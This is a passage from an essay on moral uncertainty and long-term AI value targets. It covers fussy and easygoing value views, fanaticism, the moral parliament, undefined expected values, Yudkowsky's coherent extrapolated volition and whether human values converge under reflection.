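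The bounded view that counts bads separately is fussy for a different reason. Suppose one star system's worth of good takes a civilisation more than halfway to the upper limit, and bads work symmetrically. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then lose more than half its value by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things.

Subtracting the bads first avoids this but has other odd results. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancelled a huge quantity of goods, the future would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Limiting the value of humanity's own contribution can also mean ranking one gamble above another that has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of total value in the universe.

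These are serious objections to easygoing views, but the unbounded views have implausible implications too. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds that harder to believe than the star-system example can reasonably keep a lot of credence in easygoing views. The essay's arguments make it reasonable, but not required, to have a credence above one half in fussy views.

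A small target can still be easy to hit if someone aims at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers designed them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the companion essay, argues that if the target is narrow and nobody is motivated to promote the good, society is unlikely to reach a mostly-great future. The values of 0.2 and 0.4 for q therefore make sense only for controllers that are trying to find the best future or would bargain with people who are.

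### Comparing stakes between moral views

The tenfold weight on the fussy view lowered the threshold from 0.53 to 0.10, so the weight needs a justification. An example from population ethics, again with illustrative figures, shows how hard it is to provide one. Suppose that a controller can create any one of three populations, and that the critical-level view sets the critical level at a welfare of 5. On that view, each life adds its welfare minus 5 to the total, so a life below 5 makes the total worse.

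| Population | Value on the total view (billions) | Value on the critical-level view (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion lives at welfare 2 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| 300 billion lives at welfare 5.25 | 1,575 | 75 |
| 1 billion lives at welfare 100 | 100 | 95 |

We set the middle population aside for now. A totalist wants the largest population and a critical-level theorist wants the smallest. Someone unsure which view is right might reason that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both, since both views place the same value on making an existing person happier. On that assumption, creating the largest population has higher expected value than creating the smallest if their credence in totalism is above about 62%.

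Suppose they instead set the gap between extinction and the best available population at 1 on each view. The largest population is then worth 1 on the total view and about −32 on the critical-level view, while the smallest is worth 0.05 on the total view and 1 on the critical-level view. Choosing the largest population now requires a credence in the total view above 97%. The two calculations use the same lives, moral views and evidence, and differ only in the exchange rate between the views.

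Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how it affects a choice between a safe strategy and an ambitious one. They divide credence equally among three kinds of utilitarianism: one with no limits on value, one with both upper and lower limits, and one with only an upper limit. The safe option offers a 5% chance of a eutopia, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

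If the gap between extinction and the best future counts equally on all three views, the essay's illustrative values give the safe option about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Nearly all of that loss comes from the view without a lower limit. The safe option is only slightly better under variance normalisation, which rescales the views so that the values they assign to possible outcomes have the same spread. The ambitious option is much better under a third method, which compares views in pairs using something they agree on, such as the badness of suffering.

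MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the method that fixes the gap in value between extinction and the best future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the influence of unbounded views on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of its earlier level. But it would be absurd to ignore a view about the value of large populations because we learned that the universe has more room for them.

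They tentatively conclude that more is at stake on the unbounded views, which would support giving fussy views extra weight. But they also mention a counterargument. Before learning how large the universe is, a supporter of an unbounded view would want most of that view's influence to fall in worlds where people could create even more value than in ours, leaving it little influence here. The weighting greatly affects the choice between a handoff and fixed preferences. If the fussy view's stakes are multiplied by 100, the threshold falls to about 1%, and if they are divided by 10, it rises to 92%.

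### Why average across moral views at all

These calculations use a rule similar to what MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is how strongly that view supports choosing it, all things considered, which can include rights, duties and consequences. A seizure of power might lead to a better future and still be seriously wrong, so applying the full rule to it would mean counting the wrongness of the method as well as the value of the outcome.

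A simpler rule would be to follow whichever moral view seems most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this ignores how much is at stake. In one of their cases, Susan is split evenly on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. A third option is slightly wrong either way. It seems the sensible choice because it avoids any risk of doing something extremely wrong, even though Susan can be certain that another option is better, whichever view is correct.

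One objection to averaging is that moral truths are not matters of chance, since if totalism is true, it is necessarily true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that it is also necessarily true or false that the thousandth digit of π is a 7, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. They also imagine Sophie, who thinks eating chicken is wrong if chickens are persons but doesn't know whether they are. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if her decision depended on which it was.

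These arguments give a good reason to treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty when the stakes on different views can be compared, but they don't establish how much value on one view equals a given amount on another.

### Fanaticism

An averaging rule can let a very small credence decide the outcome, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose that credence in the fussy view is 0.3, so that fixed preferences are ahead of a handoff by about 0.09. Now add a third view with a credence of 0.1%, on which a handoff is better by 1,000 units. That view shifts the comparison by 1 unit toward the handoff and reverses the decision, even though the other views together favor fixed preferences.

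*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot's designers give 99% credence to a utilitarian view, which values going left at −1 and going right at −2. They give 1% to a duty-based view, which values going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000. Weighted by credence, the average values are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the view with 99% credence favors going left.

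The result depends on the numbers that represent the duty. Dividing the duty-based values by 1,000 would send the robot left. Szabo and colleagues argue that rescaling can't simply remove such differences, because some moral prohibitions are meant to outweigh nearly everything else. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical by their formal definition, and propose ranking options by their credence-weighted median value across views, which is not fanatical by that definition.

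For a choice between two controllers with only two moral views in play, the median rule follows whichever view has more than half the credence. The threshold for a handoff would be 0.50, however large the stakes were on the fussy view. This prevents a 1% credence from determining the decision, but it also ignores a 49% credence that an option would be catastrophic, which is unacceptable when the decision is permanent.

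MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord offer two replies to fanaticism, using the case of Doug, who must decide whether to tell a lie that would save ten lives. He has 1% credence in absolutism, on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. Their first reply is that absolutism may only rank options, with no measure of how much worse one is than another. Doug could then combine the theories' rankings with a voting rule that gives each option points for its position, and absolutism would no longer automatically outweigh every other theory.

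The second reply is that even if absolutism treats a lie as infinitely worse than the loss of lives, this doesn't settle how its values compare with utilitarianism's. Perhaps a lie is equally wrong on both theories, and lives matter infinitely less on absolutism than on utilitarianism. Doug should give this interpretation some credence. Averaging will then favour the lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism, scaled this way, is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

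The second reply is ingenious, but it sets one infinite stake against another, so the result depends on small credences in abstract claims about scales. It also helps little if the stakes on a fussy view are very high but finite, and everyone agrees how to measure them. In that case, a defender of averaging may have to say that a small chance of an enormous moral mistake should decide the matter.

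### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an alternative that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The decision-maker imagines a parliament of moral theories like the one Bentham's Bulldog proposed, except that each theory gets seats according to the decision-maker's own credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before deciding.

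Newberry and Ord favour a voting method in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority then can't ignore a minority, because even a few votes for a terrible option create some chance of it happening. To avoid choosing an unpopular option by bad luck, they make a change that only an imaginary parliament could use. The delegates believe that a lottery will settle the result, but the option with the most votes wins.

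Suppose that half the delegates choosing among the three populations are totalists and half are critical-level theorists. If each side votes for its favourite, the totalists face an even chance of getting 1 or 0.05 on their own scale, an average of about 0.53. Critical-level theorists face an even chance of 1 or −32 on theirs. The middle population, with 300 billion lives at welfare 5.25, is worth about 0.79 on both scales, so all the delegates should agree to it. They can do this without settling how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on the other.

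Averaging would also choose the middle population here, but it finds compromises less reliably. Suppose the supporters of two views each value their own favourite, an extreme option, at 1, the other side's favourite at 0.1, and a compromise at 0.6. If the two sides have equal numbers of delegates, the compromise beats an even lottery between the extremes, which would be worth 0.55 to each side. Someone who averaged with equal credences but counted one view's stakes three times as heavily would score that view's favourite at 3.1 and the compromise at 2.4, so would choose the extreme. In the parliament, a view's supporters can't gain seats by claiming that everything is enormously important, which gives some protection from fanaticism.

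This protection has drawbacks. Suppose that three equally plausible views rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. In votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the parliament's judgements go in a circle. Newberry and Ord also admit that if the parliament considers its decisions separately, delegates can't trade their votes on issues they care little about for support on issues they care a lot about. Treating a whole lifetime's choices as one decision would solve this but would be too complicated to use. They think that some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that, as they describe it, shows that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices.

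The parliament has trouble with a permanent transfer of control. If the only motion is a choice between fixed preferences and a handoff, the delegates have nothing to trade, so the majority view decides and the threshold is again 0.50. Delegates for the losing view can't expect concessions later either, because the new controller will make the later decisions. The parliament works much better if the motion allows the delegates to divide resources, since a view that is easily satisfied might need only a small share. The gains from such bargains depend on who has to agree, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, examine the parliamentary idea using bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different aims reach agreements.

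### Risk and undefined expected values

Even if everyone agreed on one moral view, they might doubt that expected value should guide a decision nobody can repeat. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao considers a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other will certainly save 400. Many people prefer the safe response, although the risky one saves 500 on average.

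Zhao argues that almost everyone would choose the risky response as a general policy. Over 100 independent cases, the risky response has only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than the safe one. The cases need not be identical, since any decision is part of the long series of uncertain choices that a person, or people collectively, will make. If the best policy for the series should guide each choice, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse should maximise expected value.

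This is a strong argument for ordinary charity or medicine, where good and bad luck tend to balance out. It is weaker for a permanent choice of controller, because the stakes could exceed those of every other decision in the series combined, and nothing later could make up for a disaster. In the original example, risk aversion makes no difference if the chooser is certain of the fussy view, since a handoff offers a better chance of the same good outcome. But suppose that a handoff also has a 3% chance of an outcome worth −5. Its expected value on the fussy view is about 0.24, still above the 0.208 for fixed preferences, but a risk-averse person could reasonably refuse the handoff.

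A more basic difficulty is that the expected value of the future might not exist. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* examines what follows from three claims that many philosophers accept together. The claims are that a life's value doesn't depend on when or where someone lives it, that an outcome is better if it contains more total value, and that a gamble is better if its expected total value is higher. Totalists and critical-level theorists can accept all three.

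Some gambles have no expected value even though every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The world gains 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, loses 2 if it happens on the second, and gains 8/3 if it happens on the third. The payoffs keep alternating between gains and losses, and eventually become enormous. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the running total approaches about 0.69, but adding the terms in a different order can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

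Wilkinson also describes the Agnesi game, whose possible outcomes follow a smooth, symmetrical probability curve. The curve's tails are so thick that the gains contribute positive infinity to the average and the losses contribute negative infinity.

Any larger gamble that includes some chance of the Pasadena game also has an undefined expected value, so even a tiny probability that someone will one day play it makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson regards this argument as inconclusive. A person might know that nobody will ever play such a game, and it seems less overconfident to rule out one strange gamble than to rule out a particular amount of value.

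He finds a second argument more compelling. It concerns a future so distant that present evidence is almost no help in predicting particular events. Some form of valuable life might survive until then, and he models what follows as separate clusters of life that reproduce. He calls the model very speculative, but argues that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution of future value with the same defect as these games. If he is right, the average that r stands for in the formula doesn't exist, so expected value theory can't rank a wise and kind controller above a cruel one.

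Few people would accept that conclusion, but avoiding it means giving up an assumption. Someone could deny that distant lives count equally, or that value simply adds up. Setting upper and lower limits on value would also work, because an average of numbers between fixed limits always exists, but it would bring back the problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse find in bounded views. A suitable kind of sensitivity to risk could also limit the influence of extreme outcomes, and Wilkinson notes that this might be a new argument for risk-sensitive morality.

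Wilkinson prefers to keep all three claims and strengthen expected value theory. One simple extension would cut off both tails of the curve at equal distances from zero, average what remains, and see where the average settles as the cut-offs move outwards. For the Agnesi game, it settles at 0. Wilkinson argues that many of the extensions philosophers have proposed fail for the options people actually face, but he describes a stronger theory that may succeed. A theory of this kind could let us compare controllers again even if no single number, such as 0.406, correctly described the value of either.

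## Locking in extrapolated preferences

Anyone who planned to lock in values would need a target, and the best-known candidate is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In the worked example above, an AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated preferences had a 20% chance of reaching the best future, but that figure was a guess. A better estimate would depend on exactly what the AI computed, and on whether people would want the same things if they knew more and had thought for longer.

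### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there rather than in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

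CEV asks what humanity as a whole would choose under better conditions.

- People would know more, which would correct mistakes like Fred's.
- They would think faster and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler method after another week's thought.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. His volition then doesn't include the murder.
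- They would have grown up further together, arguing with and influencing one another. The AI should not predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI would work this out by modelling people's minds, so nobody would have to live through the extra years of learning. People's wishes would also govern the process, so a desire would count only if the person would want it to count.

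The AI consults the billions of people alive when it starts work. Chimpanzees, and presumably future people and AI systems, have no say at first, though the extrapolated humans could decide to give them one. Yudkowsky prefers a collective answer to granting each person their own wish, partly because of infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that extrapolated the infant's mind in isolation might produce something very unlike a human being.

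The programmers get no extra influence. Yudkowsky explains why by imagining al-Qaeda members who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present convictions, and to extrapolate everyone's wishes instead of only their own. They would give him the same advice, so he should follow it. This argument is persuasive for rivals who all suspect they might be wrong, but much less so for someone who feels certain.

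### Measuring agreement

Extrapolation will often give no clear answer, so Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust it. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person is equally likely to end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They might agree at once, need years of education first, or find the wish incomprehensible.

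Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly object. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

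Yudkowsky expects more agreement than present politics suggests. The wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, whereas those of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who cared about everyone, add up. Better information and clearer thinking would also settle some disputes. But he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. In that case, he says, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than force an answer.

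The programmers could then try another plausible definition of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, because anyone who kept trying could pick the definition whose results they liked. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve it or stop the project, but not edit it.

### What would be permanent

Yudkowsky's starting process could be replaced by a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all, if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. In a 2004 mailing-list message, he added that the collective volition would also make the decisions about the AI's own code, so it is not something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy.

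CEV therefore wouldn't necessarily lock in any conclusions, though it could if people's extrapolated wishes favoured doing so. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor procedure will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system. He refuses to write one himself because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he listed would be wrong.

The procedure isn't fixed either, although the choice of starting point could have permanent effects. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final systems, each justified by its own standards. Two days after the original version, he also changed his mind about the safeguards and decided that the rules requiring broad agreement for positive action should perhaps not bind the first procedure. His reason was that a rule of compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it requires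 compromise. A large enough majority might then rewrite the whole system, and minorities would have the least protection at this first step, when they most needed it.

The set of people consulted is probably the most durable part. Only its original members vote on whether to admit anyone else, and Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He also points out that many Americans of 1800, including some opponents of slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000. If reflection led everyone to the same values, running CEV on the population of 1800 would have given the same result as running it today, and the choice of people would hardly matter. Otherwise, the launch date would determine which generation's extrapolated wishes governed all the later ones.

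Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the idea, recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

### Doing what is right, or what is permissible

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers having an AI act directly on the correct moral view, if there is one. His "moral rightness" proposal is to give the AI the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to find out what that is. His "moral permissibility" proposal is to have the AI choose, from the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's CEV would prefer.

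| Instruction | If moral realism is true | If moral realism is false |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | Follows the moral truth only as far as extrapolated humans would discover it and care about it | Can work as intended, if people's wishes agree |
| Moral rightness | Follows the moral truth even where no human would want it | Has no target, so the AI needs a fallback |
| Moral permissibility | Rules out wrongdoing and otherwise follows CEV | Shuts down, as Bostrom words the instruction |

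Moral rightness would appeal to a moral realist because it avoids the awkward choices in CEV about whom to extrapolate and how much agreement to require, and it would not fail just because humans turned out to be callous. But if the correct morality requires only maximising pleasure, the AI might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humanity and let the AI use the other galaxies to maximise pleasure, and he recognises that this means not always putting morality first.

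Moral permissibility may be a sensible middle course, but only if morality leaves us some freedom of choice. On a view that permits only the best available action, it requires the same actions as moral rightness, so it doesn't protect us.

If moral realism is false, what an AI with the moral rightness goal does depends on its fallback. Bostrom suggests that it could revert to CEV or shut itself down if it became confident enough that there were no suitable moral truths. With CEV as the fallback, moral rightness does as well as CEV under anti-realism and probably comes closer to the truth under realism. That is a considerable advantage for someone who is unsure about realism and wants to do what is right. The drawback is that the AI must understand "morally right" as we mean it, and philosophers still argue about what we mean. A subtle misreading could be very hard to notice, because we would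 expect a superintelligence to reach some surprising conclusions anyway.

### When majorities go in a circle

CEV has to combine many people's extrapolated wishes, and this can fail even if each person is clear about what they want. Suppose only three people exist and, after the learning and reflection Yudkowsky describes, they still disagree about what to do with distant galaxies. Option A is to leave the galaxies wild, option B is to fill them with ordinary human societies, and option C is to fill them with digital minds designed to be happy.

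| Person | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | A, B, C | Loves wilderness and distrusts engineered happiness |
| Ben | B, C, A | Prefers human life, but thinks any happy minds are better than none |
| Carla | C, A, B | Wants happiness without suffering, and would rather have nobody than ordinary lives |

Like the three views in the moral parliament, these rankings produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The order of the comparisons would therefore determine what happens to the galaxies. If the AI compared A with B first and set the winner against C, C would win. If it started with B and C, A would win, and if it started with C and A, B would win.

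Yudkowsky's method also considers how strongly people feel, which can break the circle. Suppose each person scores their favourite at 100 and their least favourite at 0, and the middle options get 90 from Ann, 60 from Ben and 20 from Carla. The totals are 120 for A, 190 for B and 160 for C, so B wins. But if Carla's feelings are actually twice as intense as the others', her scores should count double, and C wins with 260 to B's 190. An AI that could inspect minds might find evidence about intensity, but it would still need a rule for comparing one mind's feelings with another's, a problem much like comparing stakes between moral views.

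CEV can succeed with much less than unanimity, so further reflection might help without producing full agreement. If Carla came to think that ordinary lives were better than none, her ranking would change to C, B, A. Option B would then beat each of the others by two votes to one, although the three people would still have different favourites.

If the circle remains, under Yudkowsky's original rules the AI acts only where wishes cohere. All three would presumably object if someone filled the galaxies with torture, so the AI could prevent that and leave everything else undecided. This is sensible but not neutral, because the galaxies stay wild while the AI waits, which is Ann's first choice and Ben's last. The three might do better by dividing the galaxies among themselves, but that would be a bargain between people who still disagreed.

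### Principles that cannot all be true

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method based on rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks this result may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on constraints they might escape, such as the inability to compare different people's preferences. He is more worried about conflicts between ethical principles, which can arise within a single person's mind.

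One of his examples comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It uses four principles, each of which many people would accept:

- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- It doesn't make the world worse to benefit everyone who exists and also add people whose lives are worth living.
- If a small group is very well off and a large enough group is badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above that of the worse-off group.
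- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.

Suppose the happy population in the first principle is a million people at welfare 100, and lives at 3 or below are barely worth living. If we raise the million to 101 and add an enormous number of people at 1, the result is no worse than the original, by the second principle. By the third, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2, provided we added enough people. By the fourth, it would be better for everyone to be at 3. An enormous population at 3 is therefore better than the original million at 100, which contradicts the first principle.

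An AI that ranked every pair of outcomes consistently would have to break at least one of the principles, no matter which people it learned its values from. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible at present to choose which one to give up. He would let the AI treat some comparisons as uncertain, and he proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because a single uncertain one could be settled by reasoning through the others.

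The same logic applies to Ann, Ben and Carla. If the AI treated only the choice between A and C as undecided, it would still rank A above B and B above C. Those rankings imply that A is better than C, although two of the three people think C is better. So the AI has to suspend at least two of the three majority judgements.

Eckersley lists several things an uncertain AI could do, such as waiting, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option or doing more research, but he considers none of them ideal. For CEV, his result means that even one person's wishes might have gaps that no amount of information would fill.

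### Whether people would agree after reflection

Professional philosophers, who have spent far longer than most people thinking about ethics, offer a small test. Bourget and Chalmers's *2020 PhilPapers Survey* put 100 philosophical questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), their article on the results, reports that about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On the main theories of right action, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (which bases morality on duties) and 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Some respondents endorsed more than one theory.

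This is good evidence that a career of moral reflection doesn't lead people to the same theory, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a million years with better minds. Philosophers who disagree about theories still agree on many practical questions, and specialists have professional reasons to defend different positions.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* sets a demanding standard for the longer term. Most people with power would have to reach an accurate moral view and be motivated to promote what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor lacks this motivation if they would keep doing so after learning that something else was better. The standard is high because, on a fussy view, people who agree about nearly everything could still miss most of the value.

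People from very different cultures agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support better medicine. Given enough technology, the first might design a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might see little value in it.

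Current agreement may also owe a lot to social pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon church's president announced a revelation and the church abandoned polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

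A more hopeful argument is based on moral progress. Over the last few centuries, many societies have rejected slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy. Forethought replies that we judge this trend by the values it produced, so it would look like progress to us wherever it had led. Liberal values may instead have spread because of particular historical events, because they suit industrial economies or because trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would necessarily push people towards the truth after AI has replaced human labour.

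Some of the change looks like decline on certain views. If American women had kept having at least four children each on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and a totalist might regret that the additional people were never born. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Much past progress also came from protests and strikes by oppressed groups, but chickens can't protest or strike, and neither could digital servants designed never to complain.

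These replies make past progress weak evidence for convergence, though they don't show that convergence is unlikely. If better arguments caused even part of the change, CEV would have something useful to extrapolate.

### Reflection with the help of advanced AI

AI could make moral reasoning far more thorough. Bostrom once compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy. Forethought expects that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods, and that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. These advances should remove factual mistakes and obvious logical errors.

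People might not act on what they learn about the preferences they would have after long reflection. Suppose you are choosing a birthday present for your partner, and you strongly suspect that after very long reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. You would probably buy the present anyway. Other people might consult only AI advisers that took their religion or ideology for granted, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

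Wealth could make people more altruistic, because they eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. Forethought doubts that this effect will be strong. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that. New technology will also create new ways to spend money selfishly. Some people may want endless copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rivals have.

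CEV avoids part of this difficulty because the AI acts directly on people's extrapolated wishes, without waiting for living people to take their wiser selves' advice. But Yudkowsky's rule that people's wishes should govern the extrapolation partly brings the problem back. If someone sincerely doesn't want open-ended reflection to change their religion, the AI must either extrapolate them in a way they reject or leave their religion intact. The first option overrides the person the AI is meant to represent, and the second removes much of the hope that people's extrapolated wishes will converge.

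Forethought's main argument against convergence is meant to work whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view may strike most people as strange or even alien. Some philosophers think that sincerely accepting a moral claim always gives a person some motivation to act on it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. Otherwise, people may learn the truth and have no desire to act on it.

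If moral realism is false, there are no independent moral facts to lead different people to the same answer. Suppose two people reflect and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. To want the same future, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which of countless unfamiliar experiences is best and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People could differ just as much over how to reflect, including how much weight to give first intuitions and how far to let their views change.

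One reply is that everyone might recognise the best experiences by how strongly they were drawn to them. MacAskill finds this interesting but insufficient, because people already value experiences that others find unpleasant, such as intense exercise and sad films. Rough agreement would not be enough either if, as he believes, the best use of resources is far better than almost any other.

The case is stronger under anti-realism than under realism, because a moral truth might be strange and still convince anyone who understood it, as much of modern physics does. MacAskill has become somewhat less pessimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. Much of the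 remaining hope depends on deals between people whose preferences don't converge.

For CEV in particular, it matters who would converge with whom. Forethought distinguishes three cases: almost nobody converges, humans generally converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, or a reasonably high fraction of all three converge. CEV has its clearest advantage in the second case, because humanity's wishes would conflict in the first and many other minds could find the same answer in the third. Forethought considers the second case less plausible than people commonly suppose, because shared human preferences seem too vague to single out a very narrow target, though that vagueness matters less on an easygoing view.

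### Starting points and the order of arguments

Even one person might not have a single extrapolated will. Suppose Maria accepts all four of Arrhenius's principles and then learns that they conflict. If she has just read a moving defence of equality, she may decide that an enormous population with poor lives can be better than a small happy one. If she has spent the week reading about how bad such worlds would be, she may decide that adding people can make things worse. Both versions of Maria know the same facts and have made their views consistent, but they want different futures.

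Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of result. He expects different versions of Fred, after years of education, to write different AI programs, and he would count the difference as spread. He thinks the AI should predict the whole range of people Maria could become and act only on what they have in common. If the first order of evaluation produced no agreement, he would let the AI try a second, but not every possible order. This is an honest way to deal with the problem, but the more a person's conclusions depend on chance, the less CEV can do for them.

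### Morality as a competition for status

Wei Dai, who had questioned whether lock-in could preserve anything worth having, raised a different worry in *Morality is Scary* (2021). He thinks many AI researchers picture people as confused about morality and eager to reason their way to better values, which he believes is true only of moral philosophers and a few others. He draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* to argue that most people use moral beliefs largely to win status within their group, and that this competition can drive a society to terrible extremes. If he is right, extrapolation might amplify the competition instead of correcting it, because people who had grown up further together might have had longer to outdo one another in zeal.

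Yudkowsky gives two replies in his description of CEV. People who seek status through cruelty might wish that they were kinder, and the AI would give weight to that wish. The AI could also decline to extrapolate social pressures that people would prefer to leave out. Both replies depend on enough people wanting these changes, but a zealot might wish only to be more zealous.

Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously. He imagines that only 20% of people are nice, or would become so after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. The rule wouldn't harm the majority, so only the minority would object. He thinks it unlikely that most people lack any wish to be better, but calls his evidence for this worthless. He still refuses to build in a ban on such torture, because he thinks programmers who adjusted the result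 to suit their own morality would be taking over the world. The Last Judge could stop the project, in which case Yudkowsky would consider extrapolating an idealised person with an initial push towards altruism.

That refusal is hard to accept. A ban on torture would take little from anyone, and a programmer who left it out would also be making a moral choice, with much worse consequences if the gamble failed. Yudkowsky's best defence is that a person in 1800 might have felt just as confident about rules we now find appalling. This is a good reason to have very few fixed rules, but not to have none.

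### Wishes about things we cannot understand

A superintelligence might also have options that no human could imagine. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by supposing that ants had made humans serve them. If the humans stick to tasks ants understand, such as building bridges and fighting anteaters, they can't stop a fungus that wipes out whole colonies. If the ants reward them for the satisfaction of killing anteaters, the humans breed anteaters on enormous farms to kill them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand it even when it happens.

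One of Conitzer's scenarios closely resembles CEV. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster, and engineers start building the ships. He doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case. An ant that understood relativity would have so little in common with a real ant that its opinion might not represent the real ant at all.

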